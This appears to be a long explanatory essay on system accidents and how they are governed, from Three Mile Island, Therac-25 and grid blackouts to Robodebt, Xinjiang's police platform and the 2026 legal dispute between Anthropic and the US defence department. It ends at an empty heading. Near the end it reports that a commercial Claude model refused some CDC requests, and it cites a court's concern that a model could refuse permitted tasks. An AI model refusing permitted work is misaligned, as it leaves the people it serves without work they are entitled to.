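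Headquarters sets common goals and trains everyone in them, and crews then make their own decisions on the spot, which at least partly answers Perrow's dilemma. But the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. To show that the habits made the organisations safer, they would also have needed to know how many organisations with the same habits had suffered disasters.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined near misses, although the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation seemed to favour the more optimistic theory. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the order for nuclear-armed interceptors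 to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

In another of Sagan's cases, a backup made the warning system more complex and could have caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its mission was to watch the radar station there and tell commanders whether a loss of contact with the station meant a Soviet attack. If the aircraft had crashed into the station, commanders might have lost contact with both at once and concluded that war had begun.

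Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more than the optimists. He also found that military organisations had sometimes concealed or explained away their near misses, so they learned less from them than high-reliability theory would predict. Every one of these incidents was stopped, which an optimist could cite in reply, but the one at Volk Field was stopped by an officer in a car, which was not a planned safeguard.

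### Challenger and the control of whole systems

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of a booster rocket. Engineers had first found a damaged O-ring in 1981. Each time they found more damage, they analysed it, decided that enough safety margin remained and approved the next flight. The damage came to seem acceptable because the shuttle had kept returning safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She had expected to find managers breaking rules, but they had mostly followed them.

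On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s fatal launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers objected, and the company's own managers overruled the engineers. The charts the engineers used that evening left out flights without damage to the booster seals. A presidential commission later counted seal damage on all four of the coldest earlier flights but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The company had enough data to see the danger, but its charts did not show the pattern. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after again accepting a recurring fault, this time foam that broke off the fuel tank at launch.

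Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a matter of control. In her account, a person or device must keep a system within safe limits, which requires an accurate understanding of the system's state. A controller can fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong moment, or stop too early or too late. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the flow of cooling water because they misunderstood the reactor's state. The same analysis applies to a regulator who relies on a company's reports.

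Leveson's approach also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs jolted as they unfolded, and its software treated the resulting sensor signal as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Testing each part against its specification would not have revealed the fault, because nobody had told the programmers that the software should ignore that early signal.

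### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built only eleven of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

In one mode, the Therac-25 fired a weak beam of electrons at the patient, and magnets spread it out. In the other, it fired a beam roughly a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which turned it into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The machine was dangerous if it fired the strong beam with the turntable in the electron position, because the target was not in the way. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, which were physical devices and circuits that stopped the beam if the settings did not match. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25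 and relied on software instead. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) notes that hospitals liked computer control because faster setup let them treat more patients each day.

An operator typed X for X-rays or E for electrons on a screen with the rest of the prescription. When the cursor reached the bottom line, the software treated the entry as complete and began setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to check for changes throughout, but a coding error made it stop checking after the first magnet. A separate routine moved the turntable according to the latest entry. If an operator typed X by mistake, changed it to E and returned to the bottom line within eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. Only practised operators typed fast enough to trigger this error, which programmers call a race condition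 because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

In March 1986, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed a patient named Ray Cox. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain, and indicated that he had received too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless error messages and pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Cox had received perhaps a hundred times the normal dose, and he died that August. The manufacturer, AECL, told the hospital that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had already investigated one in Ontario. After a second patient received an overdose in Tyler three weeks later, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out the typing sequence that caused the overdoses.

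The last known overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software checked the turntable only when a counter was not 0. It added 1 to the counter on each pass, but the counter could hold only numbers from 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to 0 and the software skipped the check.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis assumed that the software contained no errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, a figure for which Leveson and Turner could find no justification. The earlier Therac-20 provided better evidence about the software, because it had the same race condition that proved lethal on the Therac-25. Students at the University of Chicago sometimes blew the Therac-20's fuses by typing unusual sequences, but nobody received an overdose because the interlocks cut off the beam.

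AECL eventually added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single dangerous pulse, which Leveson and Turner described as an independent protection against both hardware and software faults. Better programming would also have been worthwhile, but Leveson and Turner pointed out that coding errors were an unusual cause of computer-related accidents, most of which came from mistakes in specifying what the software should do. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controlled the remaining hardware backups, so they were no longer fully independent of the software whose faults they guarded against.

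### The blackouts of 1965 and 2003

Electric grids became more tightly coupled as companies joined their networks to share power. Each line has relays, devices that disconnect it when they detect a fault or overload. The current then shifts at once to other lines, which may overload in turn. Operators guard against this with the *N* − 1 rule, which requires the grid to be able to survive the loss of any one of its *N* parts. After each loss, operators must promptly restore that margin.

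On 9 November 1965 a relay disconnected one of five lines that carried power north towards Toronto, because the load had risen above the relay's setting of 375 megawatts. The operators did not know the setting. The other four lines disconnected within 2.5 seconds, and the resulting cascade of failures left 30 million people without power. Utilities responded by forming the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968, but its standards were voluntary. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) compares the larger blackouts that followed.

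| Blackout | People affected | Power lost (megawatts) | Early events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, 1965 | 30 million | over 20,000 | A relay opened at a setting unknown to operators |
| New York City, 1977 | 9 million | 6,000 | Lightning struck two lines |
| West Coast, August 1996 | 7.5 million | over 28,000 | Lines sagged into untrimmed trees |
| Northeast and Midwest, 2003 | 50 million | 61,800 | Lines touched overgrown trees |

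The trouble in 2003 began at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, when its control-room alarm software stalled while processing an event at 14:14 on 14 August. The rest of the system kept collecting data, but the operators received no more alarms and no warning that the alarms had stopped. At 14:41 the computer running the alarms failed. A backup took over automatically, loaded the same stalled program and failed thirteen minutes later. Technicians restarted the main computer and thought they had fixed it, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked.

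At 15:05 a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected while carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. Two more lines did the same by 15:42, at 88 and 93 percent. The operators received no alarm for any of them. Neighbouring utilities and a nuclear plant called about odd readings, but the operators trusted their screens and dismissed at least one report as wrong or irrelevant. The regional coordinator could not see the danger clearly either, because its monitoring software was malfunctioning.

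Smaller lines then failed across northern Ohio. At 16:05:57, heavy current and low voltage triggered a short-circuit relay on the Sammis-Star line, which disconnected the line although it had no fault. The cascade was essentially over by 16:13. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the cascade. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to do this but did not realise that they needed to.

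The journalist Kevin Poulsen reported in 2004 that the manufacturer had traced the alarm failure to a race condition, the same kind of error as in the Therac-25. A simple independent check that sounded when the alarms stopped working would have warned operators whatever the cause. Perrow had classed power grids as fairly predictable systems, but by 2003 the computers that ran them had made that doubtful.

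### From voluntary grid rules to fines

Investigators of the 2003 blackout found that FirstEnergy and the regional coordinators had violated NERC's policies in seven ways, but NERC could not fine anyone. Its members voted on its standards, several of which were too vague to enforce, and it had no effective way to check whether utilities had acted on the lessons of earlier blackouts. Congress had considered a reliability bill after the 1965 blackout. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces the later plan for mandatory rules to draft bills of 1998. The 2003 blackout created the political pressure, and Congress passed the Energy Policy Act in August 2005. According to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*, the federal energy regulator approved the first 83 mandatory standards in March 2007, and from 18 June utilities could face penalties of up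 to a million dollars a day.

After cold weather caused outages in Texas in February 2011, federal investigators recommended that power companies protect their plants against freezing, but there was no penalty for ignoring the advice. Many companies did not follow it, and plants froze again in February 2021. Operators cut power to millions of homes to prevent the whole grid from collapsing, and the state counted 246 deaths. NERC introduced mandatory cold-weather rules only after this second failure.

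NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* reported that transmission outages were becoming shorter and less severe. This is encouraging, but NERC writes the rules for the grid it was assessing, and utilities had also bought better equipment since 2003. In June 2026, according to the American Public Power Association, NERC reported that the grid had remained reliable in 2025 but that the margin for error was shrinking.

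### Aviation's reports and the 737 MAX

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had thought "cleared for the approach" meant they could descend at once. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, after which United warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

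The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. If a violation was unintentional and not criminal, a pilot who reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. People have sent in about two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports do not show how common a problem is, but a single report can reveal a hazard.

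The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes separately from the regulator. Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent of the transport department in 1975, because investigators might have to criticise the regulator. Its reports cannot be used as evidence in suits for damages, which makes it easier for companies and crews to cooperate.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated how the risk to airline passengers worldwide has changed.

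| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell to about a fortieth of its earlier level. Nobody can say how much of this drop came from reporting and independent investigation, because engines, simulators and devices that warn pilots of high ground improved over the same decades. The causes are also hard to separate because those devices became compulsory on large American airliners partly as a result of the TWA crash.

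Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed during aviation's safest period, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The model's engines were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to raise the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the software used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly.

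Boeing first limited the software to moving the tail's stabiliser 0.6 degrees at a time. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development, but the safety assessment it gave the FAA still contained the lower figure. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Kroll and colleagues blame business pressure, and describe how Boeing cited a similar system on a military tanker as evidence of safety despite important differences. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the certification work.

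The night before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motor that was moving the stabiliser. The crew's written report left out important details, and the next crew did not know what to do. After the crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a repair. The agency still let the fleet fly while Boeing rewrote the software. Aviation's safeguards depend on a regulator that gets accurate information and is willing to ground aircraft.

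### Y2K and the missing disaster

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Organisations spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide to fix this "Y2K" problem, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Either the repairs had worked or the danger had been small all along. In principle:

benefit of the repairs = harm without them − harm with them − their cost

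The first term on the right is the largest unknown, because nobody observed a world that left its computers alone.

The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money spent preparing for the Y2K bug was wasted, since countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. This evidence is relevant but not conclusive, because countries that spent less often relied less on computers, and they could use software that manufacturers had already corrected at other customers' expense. Some missed errors caused harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and wrongly told more than 150 of them that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

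The best way to judge the Year 2000 repairs would be to compare repaired programs with similar unrepaired ones, as John Snow compared cholera deaths in houses with different water suppliers. Many organisations ran old programs on spare computers with the clock set forward and found real faults. But a fault in a payroll program is weak evidence about whether power stations would have failed. The repairs were probably justified for critical systems and excessive for many others.

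### CrowdStrike's update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over several days.

CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of the operating system so that it can detect attackers, and a serious error there stops the whole computer. The company's root-cause analysis, published that August, traced the crash to a rule in the update that compared 21 values, although the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program looked for the 21st, it read memory that it should not have touched. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the mismatch had not mattered. An automated checker approved the update because it was also written on the assumption that there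 would be 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the main program, but not this kind of update, which CrowdStrike sent to everyone at once to block new attacks quickly. If it had first sent the file to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed before anyone else received it. The company later adopted staged releases, which are safer but delay protection against new attacks.

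### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Lines and generators exchange reactive power, which does no useful work but affects voltage. Voltage rises when generators absorb less reactive power or when lines are lightly loaded.

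Spanish operators had spent part of the morning damping oscillations in the grid. Their measures worked but also raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, so when their output fell they absorbed less. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than required and faced no financial penalty. Operators could also lower the voltage by connecting devices called shunt reactors, but they had to do this by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the shunt reactor capacity was connected.

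| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | A further 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Generators disconnect to protect themselves when the voltage is too high. Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the rest. Many had protection settings that did not meet the rules or did not suit the grid. Spain also allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators began to disconnect. Automatic systems then cut off customers, the standard remedy for a power shortage. This could not stop a cascade caused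 by high voltage, because reducing the load on the lines can raise the voltage further.

ENTSO-E's expert panel found no single cause for the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which some commentators had blamed on renewable energy. Its account suggests that the rules for wind and solar plants mattered more than the technology, since the remedies it recommends already exist. According to ENTSO-E, experts from two unaffected grid operators led the 49-member panel, which also included people from the affected companies and their regulators. Companies that expect a court case may resist even an investigation that avoids blame. Modern Power Systems reported that the panel, which had no role in assigning liability, had struggled to get good data from several Spanish generating and distribution companies.

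### Early applications to AI

Computer scientists began applying these theories to AI well before the current generation of systems. Dietterich argued in 2018 that people and AI working together in dangerous settings should form a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where this was impossible. His example was face recognition by police in South Wales, who had scanned crowds at 15 events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but with 2,451 false alarms, 91 percent of all matches. Officers at a desk could check each match carefully, but an officer wearing a body camera and facing someone who might be armed could not.

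In 2021 Williams and Yampolskiy combined normal accident theory with research on high-reliability organisations. They reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and judged that only eight involved malicious intent. People choose which incidents to report, so the true proportion may differ. They also warned that a tool meant to explain an AI system's errors could add to the confusion if its explanations were wrong, as misleading instruments did at Three Mile Island. Kroll and colleagues have since drawn on the same research to argue that AI does not need an entirely new science of safety.

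## Automated government decisions and surveillance since 2013

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person, such as whether someone must repay a benefit. Governments adopted these systems to save money and catch fraud. A mistake in the software can spread much as CrowdStrike's faulty update did, affecting everyone the rule is applied to, whereas a clerk's mistake affects only the cases that clerk handles. Agencies also used automation to shift the burden of proof, by sending people accusations and leaving them to disprove the claims. No official had to review the case first, so often nobody noticed that the accusation made no sense.

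Most of these systems were simple, though news reports often called them AI. In a fixed-rule system, people write every step that the software follows. Machine-learning software derives a rule from past cases, and even its makers may be unable to explain a particular result.

| System | Began | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | Reclaiming benefits | Fixed rules |
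| Childcare benefit risk model, Netherlands | 2013 | Choosing claims to check | Machine learning |
| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013 | Detecting fraud by unemployed people | Fixed rules |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 | Flagging households for fraud checks | Kept secret |
| Police platform, Xinjiang | 2016 | Flagging people to investigate | Apparently fixed rules, fed partly by face-recognition cameras that use machine learning |

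### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income people on benefits reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. A mismatch could mean someone had under-reported, so staff investigated about 20,000 cases a year, often by contacting employers. In 2015 the government began to replace this work with a calculation. According to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, the department wanted to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and it relied heavily on "income averaging".

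An example with invented figures shows what went wrong. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100 in that fortnight. Jo is out of work for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full benefit. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights of the year, or $26,000 in all. Averaging spreads that sum over all 26 fortnights, so Jo appears to have earned $1,000 in each one. On that income her benefit would have been 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100), or $50 a fortnight.

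| While Jo was claiming | In fact | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The department often added a 10 percent recovery fee, which would bring Jo's false debt to $6,435. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with casual or seasonal work and people between jobs, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

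The department first wrote to people asking them to confirm or correct their income. If someone did not reply, or could no longer find payslips from years earlier, it used the average. At its peak, it started about 20,000 reviews a week. The law based a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began.

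Robodebt ran until November 2019 and, according to Mortgage Business, raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government collected about A$750 million. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* gives A$1.76 billion as the amount recovered, but that is roughly the amount demanded. The Royal Commission, led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and linked at least three suicides to it.

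Several people and institutions could have stopped Robodebt earlier. Colleen Taylor, who worked on the department's debt reviews, warned senior managers in 2017 that the debts were wrong, but the debt letters did not depend on her cooperation. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, also rejected income averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous such decisions. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, and the department did not lodge the appeals that would have brought the question before a higher body in public. The department could therefore accept that it was wrong about one person and keep using the same method on everyone else. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) records that the commission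 also criticised the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner.

### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefits in advance and checked the claims later. In 2013, after journalists exposed a benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang, politicians demanded stricter checks. The same year, the authority began using a machine-learning model, trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1. An official examined the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that this official received no explanation of the score.

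One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch state no longer recorded religion, but it still recorded nationality, which can be a proxy for ethnic origin. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept records of some 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationality after it should have deleted those records.

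A high score led only to a check, but the way officials applied the law ruined families. If a parent could not prove payment of even a small part of the required contribution to childcare costs, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back, often more than €10,000. It refused payment plans to many parents whom it accused of acting deliberately or with gross negligence. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Removing nationality from the model would have spread the checks more fairly, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have faced the same demand.

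In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Child-protection services took more than 2,000 children from affected families into care. Government statisticians found that comparable families had lost children about as often, so it is unclear how many of these removals the scandal caused. In 2024 a second parliamentary inquiry found that the state's wider campaign against fraud had disregarded people's basic rights.

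### Michigan's unemployment software

Michigan's state government, which was also responsible for the emergency managers in Flint, introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to handle unemployment benefits. It compared claims with employers' records and treated many discrepancies as fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period that included weeks of unemployment. It then sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. Workers who did not answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud and fined four times the alleged overpayment. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

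The state later reviewed the fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the software had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 that involved staff, for a total of about 44,000 false accusations. The lower error rate in cases involving staff suggests that human review helped, unless staff handled clearer cases. But a 44 percent error rate is still very bad, and many officials evidently approved what the software had suggested.

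### The police platform in Xinjiang

In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, officials wanted to save money and harmed people through error or indifference. In Xinjiang, a region of north-western China, the authorities used software as part of a deliberate campaign against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. From 2016 the police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined information from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. It recorded what people did as well as the kind of personal details held in a population register.

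Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used to enter data into the platform, and analysed its code with help from Cure53, a Berlin security company. Its 2019 report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, describes how officials used the app to record details such as a person's blood type, car colour and religious habits. The app listed 36 types of people who needed special attention, including those who seldom spoke to their neighbours or often avoided using the front door. It treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and software for getting round censorship. The platform could also send an official to question someone who had used an unusual amount of electricity or whose phone had stopped giving a signal.

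Human Rights Watch found that the platform seemed to rely largely on simple conditions, although the Chinese authorities presented it as prediction from "big data". For instance, officials were supposed to investigate if the driver of a car was not its registered owner. The researchers had access to the app but not the central computers, so they could not rule out more advanced methods on those computers. The system could be useful to the police without predicting behaviour accurately, because it gave them a reason to question almost anybody.

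Leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019 show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to what they called education and training, and detained 706 on criminal charges. The Chinese government maintains that the centres taught job skills and prevented terrorism. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity.

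### Protest and facial recognition in China

Cases like Xinjiang do not show whether AI makes a government better at preventing protest, because the police there also used mass detention. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied the question across China. It counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports between 2014 and 2020, and compared these with contracts for facial-recognition AI that police and other security agencies had signed in each prefecture, a unit of local government.

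Security agencies bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter (one standard deviation), purchases in the next quarter rose by roughly 0.7 of a contract (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. A thunderstorm may keep protesters at home, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. The researchers predicted unrest from local weather combined with whether protests were happening elsewhere in China that day. Using only this predicted unrest, they found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

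To find out whether the technology worked, they could not simply compare places that had a lot of it with places that had little, because the police bought it where they expected trouble. They asked instead whether weather that favoured protest led to less of it where the police already had more AI. Their basic estimate was:

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

Here *A* is the prefecture's existing stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average. The effect is 0.92 with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, with a stock one standard deviation higher. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in both cut the effect by about half. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference, which suggests that the result is not merely due to some prefectures being richer or better run.

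The evidence that police bought AI in response to unrest is stronger than the evidence that the AI worked. The margin of error around the estimate of 0.23 runs from almost zero to about 0.45. Although the weather is effectively random, the stock of AI is not, so prefectures that bought more may also have tightened control in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers checked past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders, and none explained the result. The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 percent of the security contracts in Xinjiang. Beraja and colleagues cautioned against concluding that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

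Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. If this continued, there would be fewer people who could refuse to suppress a protest. The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of a first security contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (49 percent) than it otherwise would have, many of them for commercial customers.

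### Linked databases and immigration enforcement in the United States

American agencies traditionally kept separate records for separate purposes, partly because of the Privacy Act of 1974. In March 2025 President Trump ordered them to share unclassified records and remove "information silos", with the stated aim of finding waste and fraud. In April the tax service agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people it wanted to deport. ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the tax service supplied about 47,000. Many immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns relying on a legal promise of confidentiality, much as people had when they answered the census before 1942. A federal judge blocked the arrangement in November 2025, but in a separate case an appeals court refused to block it in February 2026.

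Linked records also changed who had to prove citizenship. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security expanded its SAVE database so that states could check whole lists of voters. Texas checked 18 million voters and announced in October that 2,724 might not be citizens. County officials were to write to these people, who then had 30 days to prove their citizenship. In Travis County, which includes Austin, officials found that about a quarter of the 97 people on their list had already shown proof of citizenship to another state office. A citizen who missed the letter could lose their vote because two offices had not compared their files, although the share of voters flagged was tiny and the database may well have identified some who were ineligible.

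These matches don't require AI, but ICE uses AI for other tasks. In April 2025, ICE gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help select people for deportation and track their cases. The department's list of its AI uses, published in January 2026, includes a Palantir tool that helps officers find people's addresses and another that uses a language model to summarise tips from the public. The news site 404 Media reported that the address tool maps possible targets and scores how likely each one is to live at a given address. Unlike the wartime Dutch register, software that combines many sources is meant to find people even after they have left their registered homes.

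ICE officers also carry a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with government photographs. According to a department document that 404 Media obtained, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens. Congressman Bennie Thompson said ICE officials had told his staff that officers could trust a match over a birth certificate. The government says the app helps officers identify people quickly and lawfully. If Thompson's account is right, someone the app misidentified would find it very hard to prove the error on the street.

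### Anthropic and the US defence department

Intelligence and defence agencies have used the Claude AI models, made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a dispute arose between Anthropic and the U.S. Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept these two.

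On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal supply chain risk designations followed in early March.

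Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can buy records of people's movements from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of them into detailed profiles. The company also said that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. The department replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, that it had no interest in it, and that a supplier should not decide how the military operates. One official, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department call them for permission if it needed an exception. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the objection more generally, arguing that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

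This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk. The courts disagreed about whether the department could do that. Anthropic sued in two places because the department had used two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in that case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The department's whole explanation was a four-page memo, and the department did not dispute that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the department had installed it. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael was still negotiating and wrote to the company, "I think we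 are very close here."

In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled for the department on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. The judges held that under this second law it mattered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the ruling depended largely on the words "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to cover control without hostile purpose.

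The majority had a point about future models, because training affects what a model refuses to do. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic then helped resolve the problem. But Lin noted that the department tests each new model before using it, and the department conceded to her that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models. On the majority's reading, almost any AI developer that trains a model to refuse some requests could count as a supply-chain risk.

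The September ruling lets the department remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but does not bar other agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

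### How long the remedies took

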